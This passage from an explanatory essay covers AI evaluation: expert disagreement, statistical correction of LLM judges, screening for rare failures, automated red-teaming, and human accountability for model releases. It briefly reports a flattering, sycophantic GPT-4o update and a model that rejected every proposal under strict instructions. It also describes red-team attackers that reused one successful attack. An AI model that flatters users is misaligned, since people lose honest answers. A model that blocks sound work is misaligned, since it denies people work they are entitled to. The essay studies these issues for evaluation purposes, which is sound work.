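A question about a child's fever that leaves out the child's age might fall into the last group. OpenAI could reduce some disagreement by supplying such details, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians may also be inconsistent with themselves, as TREC's assessors were, but the data can't show this because none of them graded the same case twice. In 94% of cases only two physicians voted, so when they disagreed there was no majority for a gold label.

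*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test that uses HealthBench's measure of agreement, found that agreement also depends on which model wrote the answer. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, graded 23 sets of model answers to the same 250 cases. For the three models on which the groups agreed most, macro F1 fell below 0.6 in only 5% to 7% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, it fell below 0.6 in more than 28%. Evaluators therefore need to recheck an LLM judge that matches physicians on one model's answers before they trust it on another model's.

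In April 2026, OpenAI followed HealthBench with *HealthBench Professional*, a test based on the work of clinicians. According to the abstract, the test uses conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases, which should remove some ambiguous criteria before the judge applies them.

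OpenAI also chose examples that were difficult for its own current models. This leaves room for later models to improve, but the scores cannot show how often clinicians get a poor answer. It may also complicate comparisons with other companies' models. In *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, a guide to Anthropic's tools, Martin (2026) warns that a test made from one model's failures can end up measuring that model's particular weaknesses. He recommends choosing cases that a person judges to be hard for reasons they can explain.

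### Correcting the judge with 1,000 expert labels

A judge that makes mistakes can still help estimate a failure rate if experts measure how far its total is off. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this, named after the machine predictions it corrects. The formula is

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (expert's label − judge's label) on the checked answers

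Suppose a judge reads a million answers and flags 4% as failures. Physicians check 1,000 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician flags | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Physician passes | 15 | 925 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The physicians flag 6% of the sample and the judge flags 4%, so the average gap is 2 percentage points. Adding this gap to the judge's 4% gives an estimate of 6%. Without the correction, the evaluators would have reported 4%, plus or minus 0.04 points. That range includes only random sampling error, which is small with a million answers, and not the error from the judge's mistakes.

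The uncertainty in the corrected figure comes almost entirely from the 1,000 checked answers. The gap is +1 for 35 of them, −1 for 15 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.05 − 0.02², or 0.0496. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.0496 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. With the physicians' labels alone, the variance is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564, and the margin is 1.5 points, so adding the judge's labels for a million answers narrows the margin by about a tenth of a point.

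A poor enough judge would make the estimate worse, because its mistakes would add noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value, calculated from the data, is about 0.59 here. It reduces the margin to 1.3 points, so the 1,000 physician labels give as precise an estimate as about 1,300 labels would without a judge. With the best λ, the method is essentially never worse than using the experts alone.

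The second formula also makes it easier to see what the judge contributes. Suppose the judge had flagged 4.5% of the million answers but only 4% of the sample. The sample would probably contain slightly fewer failures than usual, so the estimate would rise from 6% to 6.3%.

The checked answers have to come from the same population as the rest. If the physicians had read only the 40 flagged answers, they would have confirmed 25 failures and missed the other 35. Evaluators can deliberately check more flagged answers if they weight each group properly afterwards. In this example, checking 100 flagged and 900 unflagged answers would make the 1,000 labels as informative as about 1,400, up from about 1,300.

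Correction also cannot fix the experts' own mistakes. The corrected figure estimates how many answers the physicians would have flagged if they had read all million, so it will not include errors they all overlook, such as an outdated dose.

### Reusing a judge's error rates

Some methods start from how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimate. The simplest correction of this kind is

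failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge in the example caught 25 of 60 failures (41.7%) and falsely flagged 15 of 940 good answers (1.6%). The formula gives (4 − 1.6) / (41.7 − 1.6), or 6% again.

Measuring these two rates once and reusing them for every later model is risky, because small changes can spoil the result. Suppose the judge flags 2% of a new model's answers. With the old error rates, the estimated failure rate is 1%. But if the new model writes more clearly and the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, the same 2% implies a failure rate of 2.5%. Fresh expert labels would show the difference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a human-labelled set essential for this reason, though it also finds conditions under which a corrected judge gives a more precise result than people alone.

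Evaluators should decide how many labels they need before they hire anyone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count a model's labels as expert labels plan samples that are too small. To measure the 6% failure rate to within half a percentage point, evaluators would need about 8,700 physician labels without the judge and 6,600 with it. At five minutes a label, the judge would save the physicians about 170 hours but leave them with about 550 hours of work.

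### Why a judge may save only half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no better than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many answers it grades.

The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. At best, the judge multiplies the effective number of expert labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). If the judge is wrong at least as often as the model fails, but no more than half the time, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the multiplier cannot exceed 2.

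The reason is easiest to see when failures are rare. A model that fails on 6% of answers leaves the judge only 60 failures to find in every 1,000. If the judge is also wrong about 60 answers, its mistakes are as numerous as the failures it is supposed to count. How much it helps then depends on what kind of mistakes it makes:

| Judge, for 1,000 answers with 60 failures | Agreement with experts | What 1,000 expert labels are worth |
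|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 94% | 1,000 |
| Catches 25, with 15 false alarms | 95% | 1,300 |
| Catches all 60, with 60 false alarms | 94% | 1,900 |
| Catches all 60, with 10 false alarms | 99% | 6,600 |

If experts flag 6% of answers, a judge that flags nothing agrees with them 94% of the time but is useless. High agreement is therefore not enough to justify using a judge, though developers often cite it.

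In the worked example, the judge agreed with the physicians on 95% of answers and the model was right on 94%, so the strict limit narrowly doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier cannot exceed 2/ε. Here ε is 5/6, so the limit is 2.4, compared with the judge's actual multiplier of 1.3.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

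- Each answer either passes or fails. Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit for judges that report how confident they are, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- Experts check a simple random sample, and their labels are correct.
- The method must give the right answer on average, whatever the judge's biases, and cannot use the content of individual questions to predict where the judge will be wrong.
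- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

The last assumption often fails. A program can check in a second whether software passes its tests, though the software may have taken hours to write. Rubrics make judgement easier because physicians have already worked out what a good answer contains. A strong model grading a much weaker one can also make far fewer mistakes than the weaker model does.

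Even so, the gain can be small. If GPT-4.1 and the physicians used the label "met" equally often in HealthBench, the correlation between their labels would equal the kappa of 0.42. Its square is about 0.17, so adding GPT-4.1's labels would make an estimate from 1,000 physician labels about as precise as one from 1,200. The gain is small partly because physicians disagree among themselves, and labels from a second physician would add about as little.

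Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gain on existing tests. On multiple-choice questions, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 for every model in a test of chatbot answers, where GPT-4 stood in for expert graders. When a judge reported its confidence, the multiplier rose, and it slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was five percentage points less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test.

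The limit matters most to developers who want to rank new models. At 95% agreement, a judge can overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so evaluators can be sure of the order only if the true scores differ by more than 10 points. Leading models usually differ by much less, so evaluators need expert labels for each model and cannot correct every model's score by the same amount.

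Dorner and colleagues note that the same limit applies to cheap human labels. If crowd workers are wrong about medical answers more often than the chatbot is, labels from thousands of them cannot replace more than half of the physicians' labels.

### Failures too rare for the checked sample

Correction does little to improve estimates of failures that occur a few times in 10,000 answers, because a checked sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. For these failures, a judge is more useful for choosing which answers people should read.

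Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations for signs of misuse, as *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text.

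With Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those the classifier gave high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they do not show what share of harmful conversations the method finds. Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

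A 1% false-positive rate also gives reviewers many harmless conversations to read. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the 78% detection rate holds for real harm, a million conversations would yield 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would find about one harmful conversation in every 14 flagged, which is why the priority score matters.

Screening is better for finding failures than for estimating how many there are. Suppose a judge flags 10,000 of a million medical answers, and physicians read all the flagged answers and confirm 200 failures. They also read 10,000 of the unflagged answers and find none. Up to about 300 failures could remain among the other unflagged answers, so the total may be anywhere from 200 to 500. If the physicians had read 20,000 random answers instead, they would have expected to find only 4 to 10 failures. Screening gives the developer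 far more examples to fix, but the physicians still have to check unflagged answers to learn what the judge is missing.

### Programs that attack models

Automated red-teaming uses programs, often language models, to write attacks and grade the replies. It can make far more attempts than people can and repeat the same attacks after each change to a model, so results for different versions can be compared.

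Developers often build these tests from experts' work. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes more than 150 hours that biosecurity experts spent attacking and assessing the company's model. One aim was to turn their knowledge into automated tests that the company could run repeatedly.

Automated attackers can now outperform people at some of this work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that an Anthropic system outperformed people at finding weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours. But a system that wins more tests may not find a wider range of failures, because a program rewarded for every successful attack may keep using the first one that works. Ethan Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, when they trained one language model to provoke offensive replies from another. Their most aggressively trained attacker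 succeeded in more than 40% of attempts, but many of its questions were versions of asking the other model what it would do if it were invisible.

Evaluators can compare the range of failures that people and programs find by grouping the failures by type and checking how many types appear on both lists. Suppose people find 20 types, a program finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. If the two searches were independent, the model would have about 60 types of failure (20 × 30 / 10), including about 20 that neither search found. If people and programs tend to overlook the same types, the real total is higher.

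How to combine expert and automated red-teaming is still unsettled. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues organised a workshop, described in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), on increasing the volume of red-teaming while keeping people's expertise at its centre. One topic was how to calibrate automated attacks against experts' work, which could let people spend less time rewording known attacks and more time looking for new kinds.

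### Checking the grader

All these methods depend on a grader that somebody has tested. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns that such a claim is only as sound as the test behind it. The tests have to cover requests for harmful material and also harmless requests that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A grader that only recognises refusals would be able to judge responses to the harmful requests but not to the harmless ones.

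Martin advises developers to grade answers with ordinary code where they can, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. For open-ended answers, they should give an LLM judge a list of claims to check instead of a scale from 1 to 5. The judge should not be the model under test. If it compares two versions, developers should present them in random order and not reveal which is new. They should fix a grader that gives different verdicts on identical answers, and they may also need to fix a task that every model always fails.

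Martin also says that two experts should reach the same verdict on a good task. That rule makes sense for testing whether software works, but applying it strictly to medicine would remove many of the cases on which HealthBench's physicians disagreed. This would make the test more reliable but less like medical practice.

Anthropic's tool grades a handful of cases for the user to check. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) tried it on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. He found that it prompted him to approve grades without enough context, and to choose which failure to test for before he had looked at the conversations. He recommends reading real data first, because otherwise users cannot know whether the proposed failure ever happens.

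A handful of grades is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate. If a user checks ten and all are right, the judge could still be wrong about a quarter of the time. The check is weaker still when failures are rare. If 6% of answers fail, a judge that passes everything would get a perfect score on more than half of all random samples of ten, because those samples contain no failures. Users should therefore include some known failures in the check and use a separate random sample to estimate how often failures occur.

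The labels used for checking have to come from people, as they do in Bing's weekly audit, but this is easy to overlook when expert labels are scarce. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested models that judge computer code on 54 examples, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated to those experts had labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement was between one model and another. The paper describes this as a real weakness, but a developer who saw only the final agreement figure would not know that most of the labels came from a model.

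## Which judgements still have to come from people

A developer might insist on human judgement for either of two reasons. People may judge more accurately than any available model, though the next model could change that. Or a judgement may count only because a particular person made it, in which case even a more accurate model can't replace that person. If a model could predict from a patient's records, with 95% accuracy, whether she will agree to an operation, the surgeon would still need her consent, even when the prediction is right. But if a model reads X-rays more accurately than radiologists do, a hospital no longer has a medical reason to have radiologists read them, though it may still have a legal one.

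Researchers have tested AI against human experts at peer review, in which scholars assess each other's papers before publication. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took 124 draft papers and 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts well for constructive comments. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts and GPT-5.5 compare the reviews blind. The AI reviews did better on every criterion, cited no invented sources, and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones. Models can favour text written by other models, so King and Worthington also asked former journal editors to judge a sample. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. King and Worthington did not measure whether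 authors' papers improved after the reviews. Other comparisons have been less one-sided, including one they cite of reviews of 119 medical articles, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can do the human reviewer's job of improving a paper, but argues that an accountable editor still has to decide what to publish. Better reviews would not remove that need, because the argument is about who may decide for the journal and who has to defend the decision afterwards.

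### What users need and whose values count

People know what they want from an answer and what they would give up to get it. Someone whose father is dying may want a blunt prognosis or a gentle one, and a chatbot often can't make its answer both as blunt and as gentle as possible. Two raters may therefore prefer different answers even though both understood them perfectly.

Raters can disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because they have different priorities. For *TASTE*, a test of research judgement, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded AI safety researchers discussing why they had scored the same proposals differently. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. A more careful or better-read judge could avoid these problems. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique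 would work, and experiments might eventually settle these. But 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and no fact about the proposals could show which weighting was correct.

Such differences can be cultural. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million online decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People in a group of mainly Asian and Middle Eastern countries showed a much weaker preference for saving the young over the old than people elsewhere. People in different professions can also disagree. A lawyer may want a chatbot to tell a tenant to say nothing to her landlord before getting advice, while a social worker may want it to suggest an early, friendly conversation.

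An average over raters depends on whom the developer chose to count, but it doesn't show that choice. Suppose 70% of raters in one country and 20% in another prefer the blunt prognosis. If a developer recruits 800 raters from the first country and 200 from the second, 60% overall prefer it. If it recruits 500 from each, only 45% do, so the majority favours the other answer even though no rater has changed their mind.

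A model can do much of the work of finding out what people want. Bing's labelling model agreed with searchers more closely than Microsoft's employees did, so the company did not need to ask a searcher about every result. A model might also predict each country's preferences separately. But such predictions can be shallow. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' earlier choices, the models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a researcher liked. Those rules would fail when the researcher encountered an unfamiliar technique.

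Even with perfect predictions, the developer would have to decide whether to weight the two countries equally, weight them by number of users, or give them different answers. Someone with the authority to make that decision has to make it, and a developer that never discusses it still makes it by choosing which raters to recruit. People have to speak for each affected group on each new kind of question, and again when their views change, but another billion answers to familiar questions add little human work.

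### Failures nobody has listed

A grader with a list of 20 known failures checks only for those, so its scores won't show a failure that nobody has thought of. A person reading the same conversations may notice one, such as an apartment-leasing assistant answering a caller's question about step-free access with information about parking.

In September 2026, Hamel Husain tried Anthropic's evaluation tool on a leasing assistant. The tool suggested several possible failures and recommended testing how the assistant transferred calls to staff. Husain and a colleague accepted the recommendation, guessing that most users would. The tool then built a single test from four different checks, including whether the assistant asked the caller to confirm twice and whether it talked aloud about "triggering" a transfer. A conversation had to pass all four checks to pass the test, so the company could not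 have told from a fall in the pass rate what had gone wrong.

Yet the tool also found problems that other automated approaches had missed, including problems with handing callers to staff, formatting and voice calls. Husain called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that searches in one go. He teaches a paid course on evaluation and has published his own tools, so he had little reason to exaggerate the success of an automated rival. He still prefers to explore the data repeatedly with an AI agent's help. His trial covered one assistant, and he did not count the problems that the tool missed.

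Inventing a new evaluation seems to be harder for models than spotting problems in existing conversations. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Any particular views the researchers have about what makes an evaluation useful are unlikely to explain this result on their own.

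Models may learn to generate good candidates before they learn to choose among them. *rTaste* (2026) tested agents that read a new paper and proposed follow-up experiments. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, supplied most of the proposals that the study's judges considered both non-obvious and beyond the original paper. But the study found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked as its best was better than the one it wrote first. If the same is true of failures, software could list them while people decide which ones matter. In Husain's case, somebody at the leasing company would have to decide whether a clumsy transfer is worse than a wrong answer about access.

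The claim that people notice more than automated tools do is about accuracy, and better tools could prove it wrong. Until then, the work for people grows with every new model, use and group of users. It also grows somewhat with volume, because a failure that happens once in ten million answers will occur about 100 times in a billion. If software collects and groups suspicious conversations, people need to read only a few examples of each new kind.

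### Work that cannot be checked

A computer can run a program's tests or verify a proof, but checking a research proposal takes months of carrying it out, and even a project that fails may have been worth trying. Developers therefore rely on the opinions of experienced people.

*TASTE*, released in August 2026, measures how well models match researchers' opinions of research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety. Ten researchers with between six months' and four years' experience in the field divided up the proposals so that four of them scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least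 two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing could explain the other models' results.

People outscored the models, but the comparison covered only pairs that a person had already found easy to separate. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because with 92 pairs each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way.

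A further objection is that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal alone, and about four more to discuss it. Fable 5 had no discussion partner and reasoned for a few thousand words at most. A funder deciding whether to pay for a four-month project would probably take longer, so *TASTE* compares something closer to first impressions. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests that time matters for models too. However, most other models showed no consistent gain.

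One bias explains part of Fable 5's gap. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models tended to favour the more direct answer despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Hiding the question improved accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

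In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used a different answer key and got almost the opposite result. They reduced 120 management papers to short pitches without methods or results. Judges graded each pitch on a four-level scale, and a grade counted as correct if it matched the rank of the journal that had published the paper. Guessing would score 25%, and eleven leading general models averaged 31%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right on 42% of the pitches where the vote had a clear winner. A small open model reached 59% after being fine-tuned (trained further) on about 4,500 other pitches and their journals' ranks.

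A journal's rank is a weak measure of an idea's quality. Editors accepted the papers after seeing methods and results that the pitches left out, and rank also reflects prestige. The fine-tuned model had learned what each kind of journal publishes and may also have learned the journals' prejudices. The experts hardly agreed on grades (kappa 0.05), though they agreed somewhat more on which pitches were better than others.

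The general models also seemed to have trouble judging where one grade ends and the next begins. Six of the eleven never used the lowest grade. When Gong and colleagues instead asked for the better of two pitches, three general models were right 74% to 79% of the time, and a fine-tuned model was right 84% of the time. A model can learn a field's grade boundaries from examples, but those examples come from people and go out of date. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 47%, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58%. The version trained on older papers rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional, because competition for the top journals had since increased.

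Leniency matters most if a model decides which projects go ahead. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and asked whether the planned experiments could test the idea properly. The models approved 74% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had found weak, and 92% of the sound ones. If 80 of 100 proposals were weak, the models would approve about 59 weak ones and 18 sound ones, so 76% of the approved proposals would be weak, compared with 80% before screening.

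The conference's reviewers had seen the results, which might have influenced their opinions, so Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. On the full set, stricter instructions cut approvals of weak proposals to 20%, but also cut approvals of sound ones to 36%, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody measured how well a second group of researchers would have done.

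Later models have overtaken people on at least one part of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight machine-learning problems. Each contestant decided which experiments to run, and the same AI agent wrote the code for every contestant. To reach the same result as the best human expert on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time and cost about a thirtieth as much. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, measurable results, so Opus 5.5 could learn from each experiment before designing the next.

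| Test | What counts as correct | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* | A confident researcher's preference | 77% | 60% (Fable 5) |
| Management pitches | Rank of the journal | 42% (majority vote) | 31% (general), 59% (fine-tuned) |
| *SoundnessBench* | Researchers' verdict on the plan | not measured | approved 65% of weak plans |
| *TasteVal* | Measured result of the experiments | 1 (best expert) | 2.3 times as efficient (Opus 5.5) |

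People did best where answers were scored against other people's opinions, so part of their lead may come from resembling one another. The same doubt applies to *IdeaTaste* (2026), which had six current models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching those ideas, but even an excellent idea would have counted as a miss if no researcher had published it. However, experts who reviewed the proposals blind gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared, which makes it less likely that the models had found overlooked opportunities.

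In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) assessed the choice of a research question separately from the design of the study. They had 19 models, up to Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders blindly compared the proposals with condensed papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. From January 2026 onwards, the graders judged most new models' designs more convincing than Snyder's but usually found the models' questions less valuable.

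The students did not consistently agree about which questions were valuable, and Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, no improvement in models would close the gap. Their test is poor evidence for this because the graders did not know who had written what. A simpler explanation is that there was no shared standard for a model to meet.

If a person has to read every piece of uncheckable work, the reading time grows in proportion to the volume. The models in *IdeaTaste* wrote more than 90,000 proposals. At ten minutes each, one person would need about seven and a half years of full-time work to read them once. Developers will therefore be tempted to use model judges first for uncheckable work, where it is hardest to find out whether the judges are any good.

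### Effects on people

Some evaluations need people as subjects rather than as judges. A researcher can test whether patients can follow a chatbot's instructions for a new medicine by giving the instructions to 100 patients and counting how many measure the right dose. A pharmacist or an LLM judge can rate the instructions as clear, but that rating is a prediction of what patients will do. Patients may also say they understood the instructions and then measure the wrong dose.

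Researchers ran the biology trial with 153 novices for the same reason. No grader could have judged, just by reading a model's answers, how much they would help a beginner in a laboratory.

Simulation is the main alternative to trials with people. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models predicted the results of social-science experiments with a correlation of about 0.85. Such predictions could help researchers choose which trials to run. But correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. If a model predicted every effect to be twice its real size, the correlation would still be 1. For a dangerous skill, the size of the effect is what matters. A new model may also affect people in ways that no earlier experiment has recorded.

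Developers also compare models with people when they say that a model has passed human level. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for their eight problems and barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments. With an average of three experts per problem, "the best human expert" means the best of about three. A larger group would probably have set a higher standard.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect, not on how many answers a model gives. To detect a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, a researcher needs roughly 430 people in each group. More people are needed as developers release more models that might have new effects. Trials are slow, so their results may describe a model that few people still use, as happened with the biology trial. This makes a trial a weaker guide to the current model, but it doesn't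 make simulated novices equivalent to real ones.

### Answering for a release

A person has to decide whether to release a model, because the decision takes more than an estimate of risk. Whoever decides needs the authority to delay a product that colleagues have promised to customers, and may have to justify the choice to a regulator or a court. A court can order a company to pay damages and a board can dismiss an executive, but neither can impose a comparable penalty on a model that gave bad advice.

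Researchers already divide their own work along these lines. Baig and colleagues used Claude and GPT models to write code, search the literature and edit their paper, and stated that they had reviewed the results and took full responsibility for them. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that they let agents decide research priorities or spending. The companies may not have trusted the agents' judgement yet, so this finding does not prove that they think these decisions must stay with people.

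The best argument against requiring a person's approval is that the approval can mean little. An executive who has an hour to approve a 200-page safety assessment written by a model takes the blame but contributes little judgement. The court expert who checked a language model's legal labels for Fernandes and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the model's advice is usually better than the executive's, an executive who overrules it may also make releases more dangerous.

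People responsible for a decision can decide badly even with good advice. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after some of its expert testers said something felt off. Accountability did not prevent the mistake, but identifiable people could then withdraw the update and explain what went wrong.

A person can be accountable for a decision without making every judgement behind it, as a ship's captain relies on radar and still answers for a collision. A developer could let models assess the evidence, provided the person who signs off can question the assessment, order further tests and refuse approval. The developer could check whether that person catches problems by occasionally inserting a serious known fault into an assessment, much as Dietz and colleagues recommend planting wrong labels to see whether human checkers notice.

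People could also exercise this authority less often. A board might approve a rule allowing small updates to go out automatically if they pass certain tests, and review only new models itself. The company would still be responsible for the rule and for any updates released under it that nobody had reviewed. Deciding which updates count as small would then be one of the most important human judgements in the process.

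More releases require more release decisions, however many answers the system produces. Google launched about 13 changes a day to its search engine in 2023, and a single change may affect billions of searches. If developers release changes faster without adding people who can refuse them, each decision gets less attention, though the same people remain liable for it.
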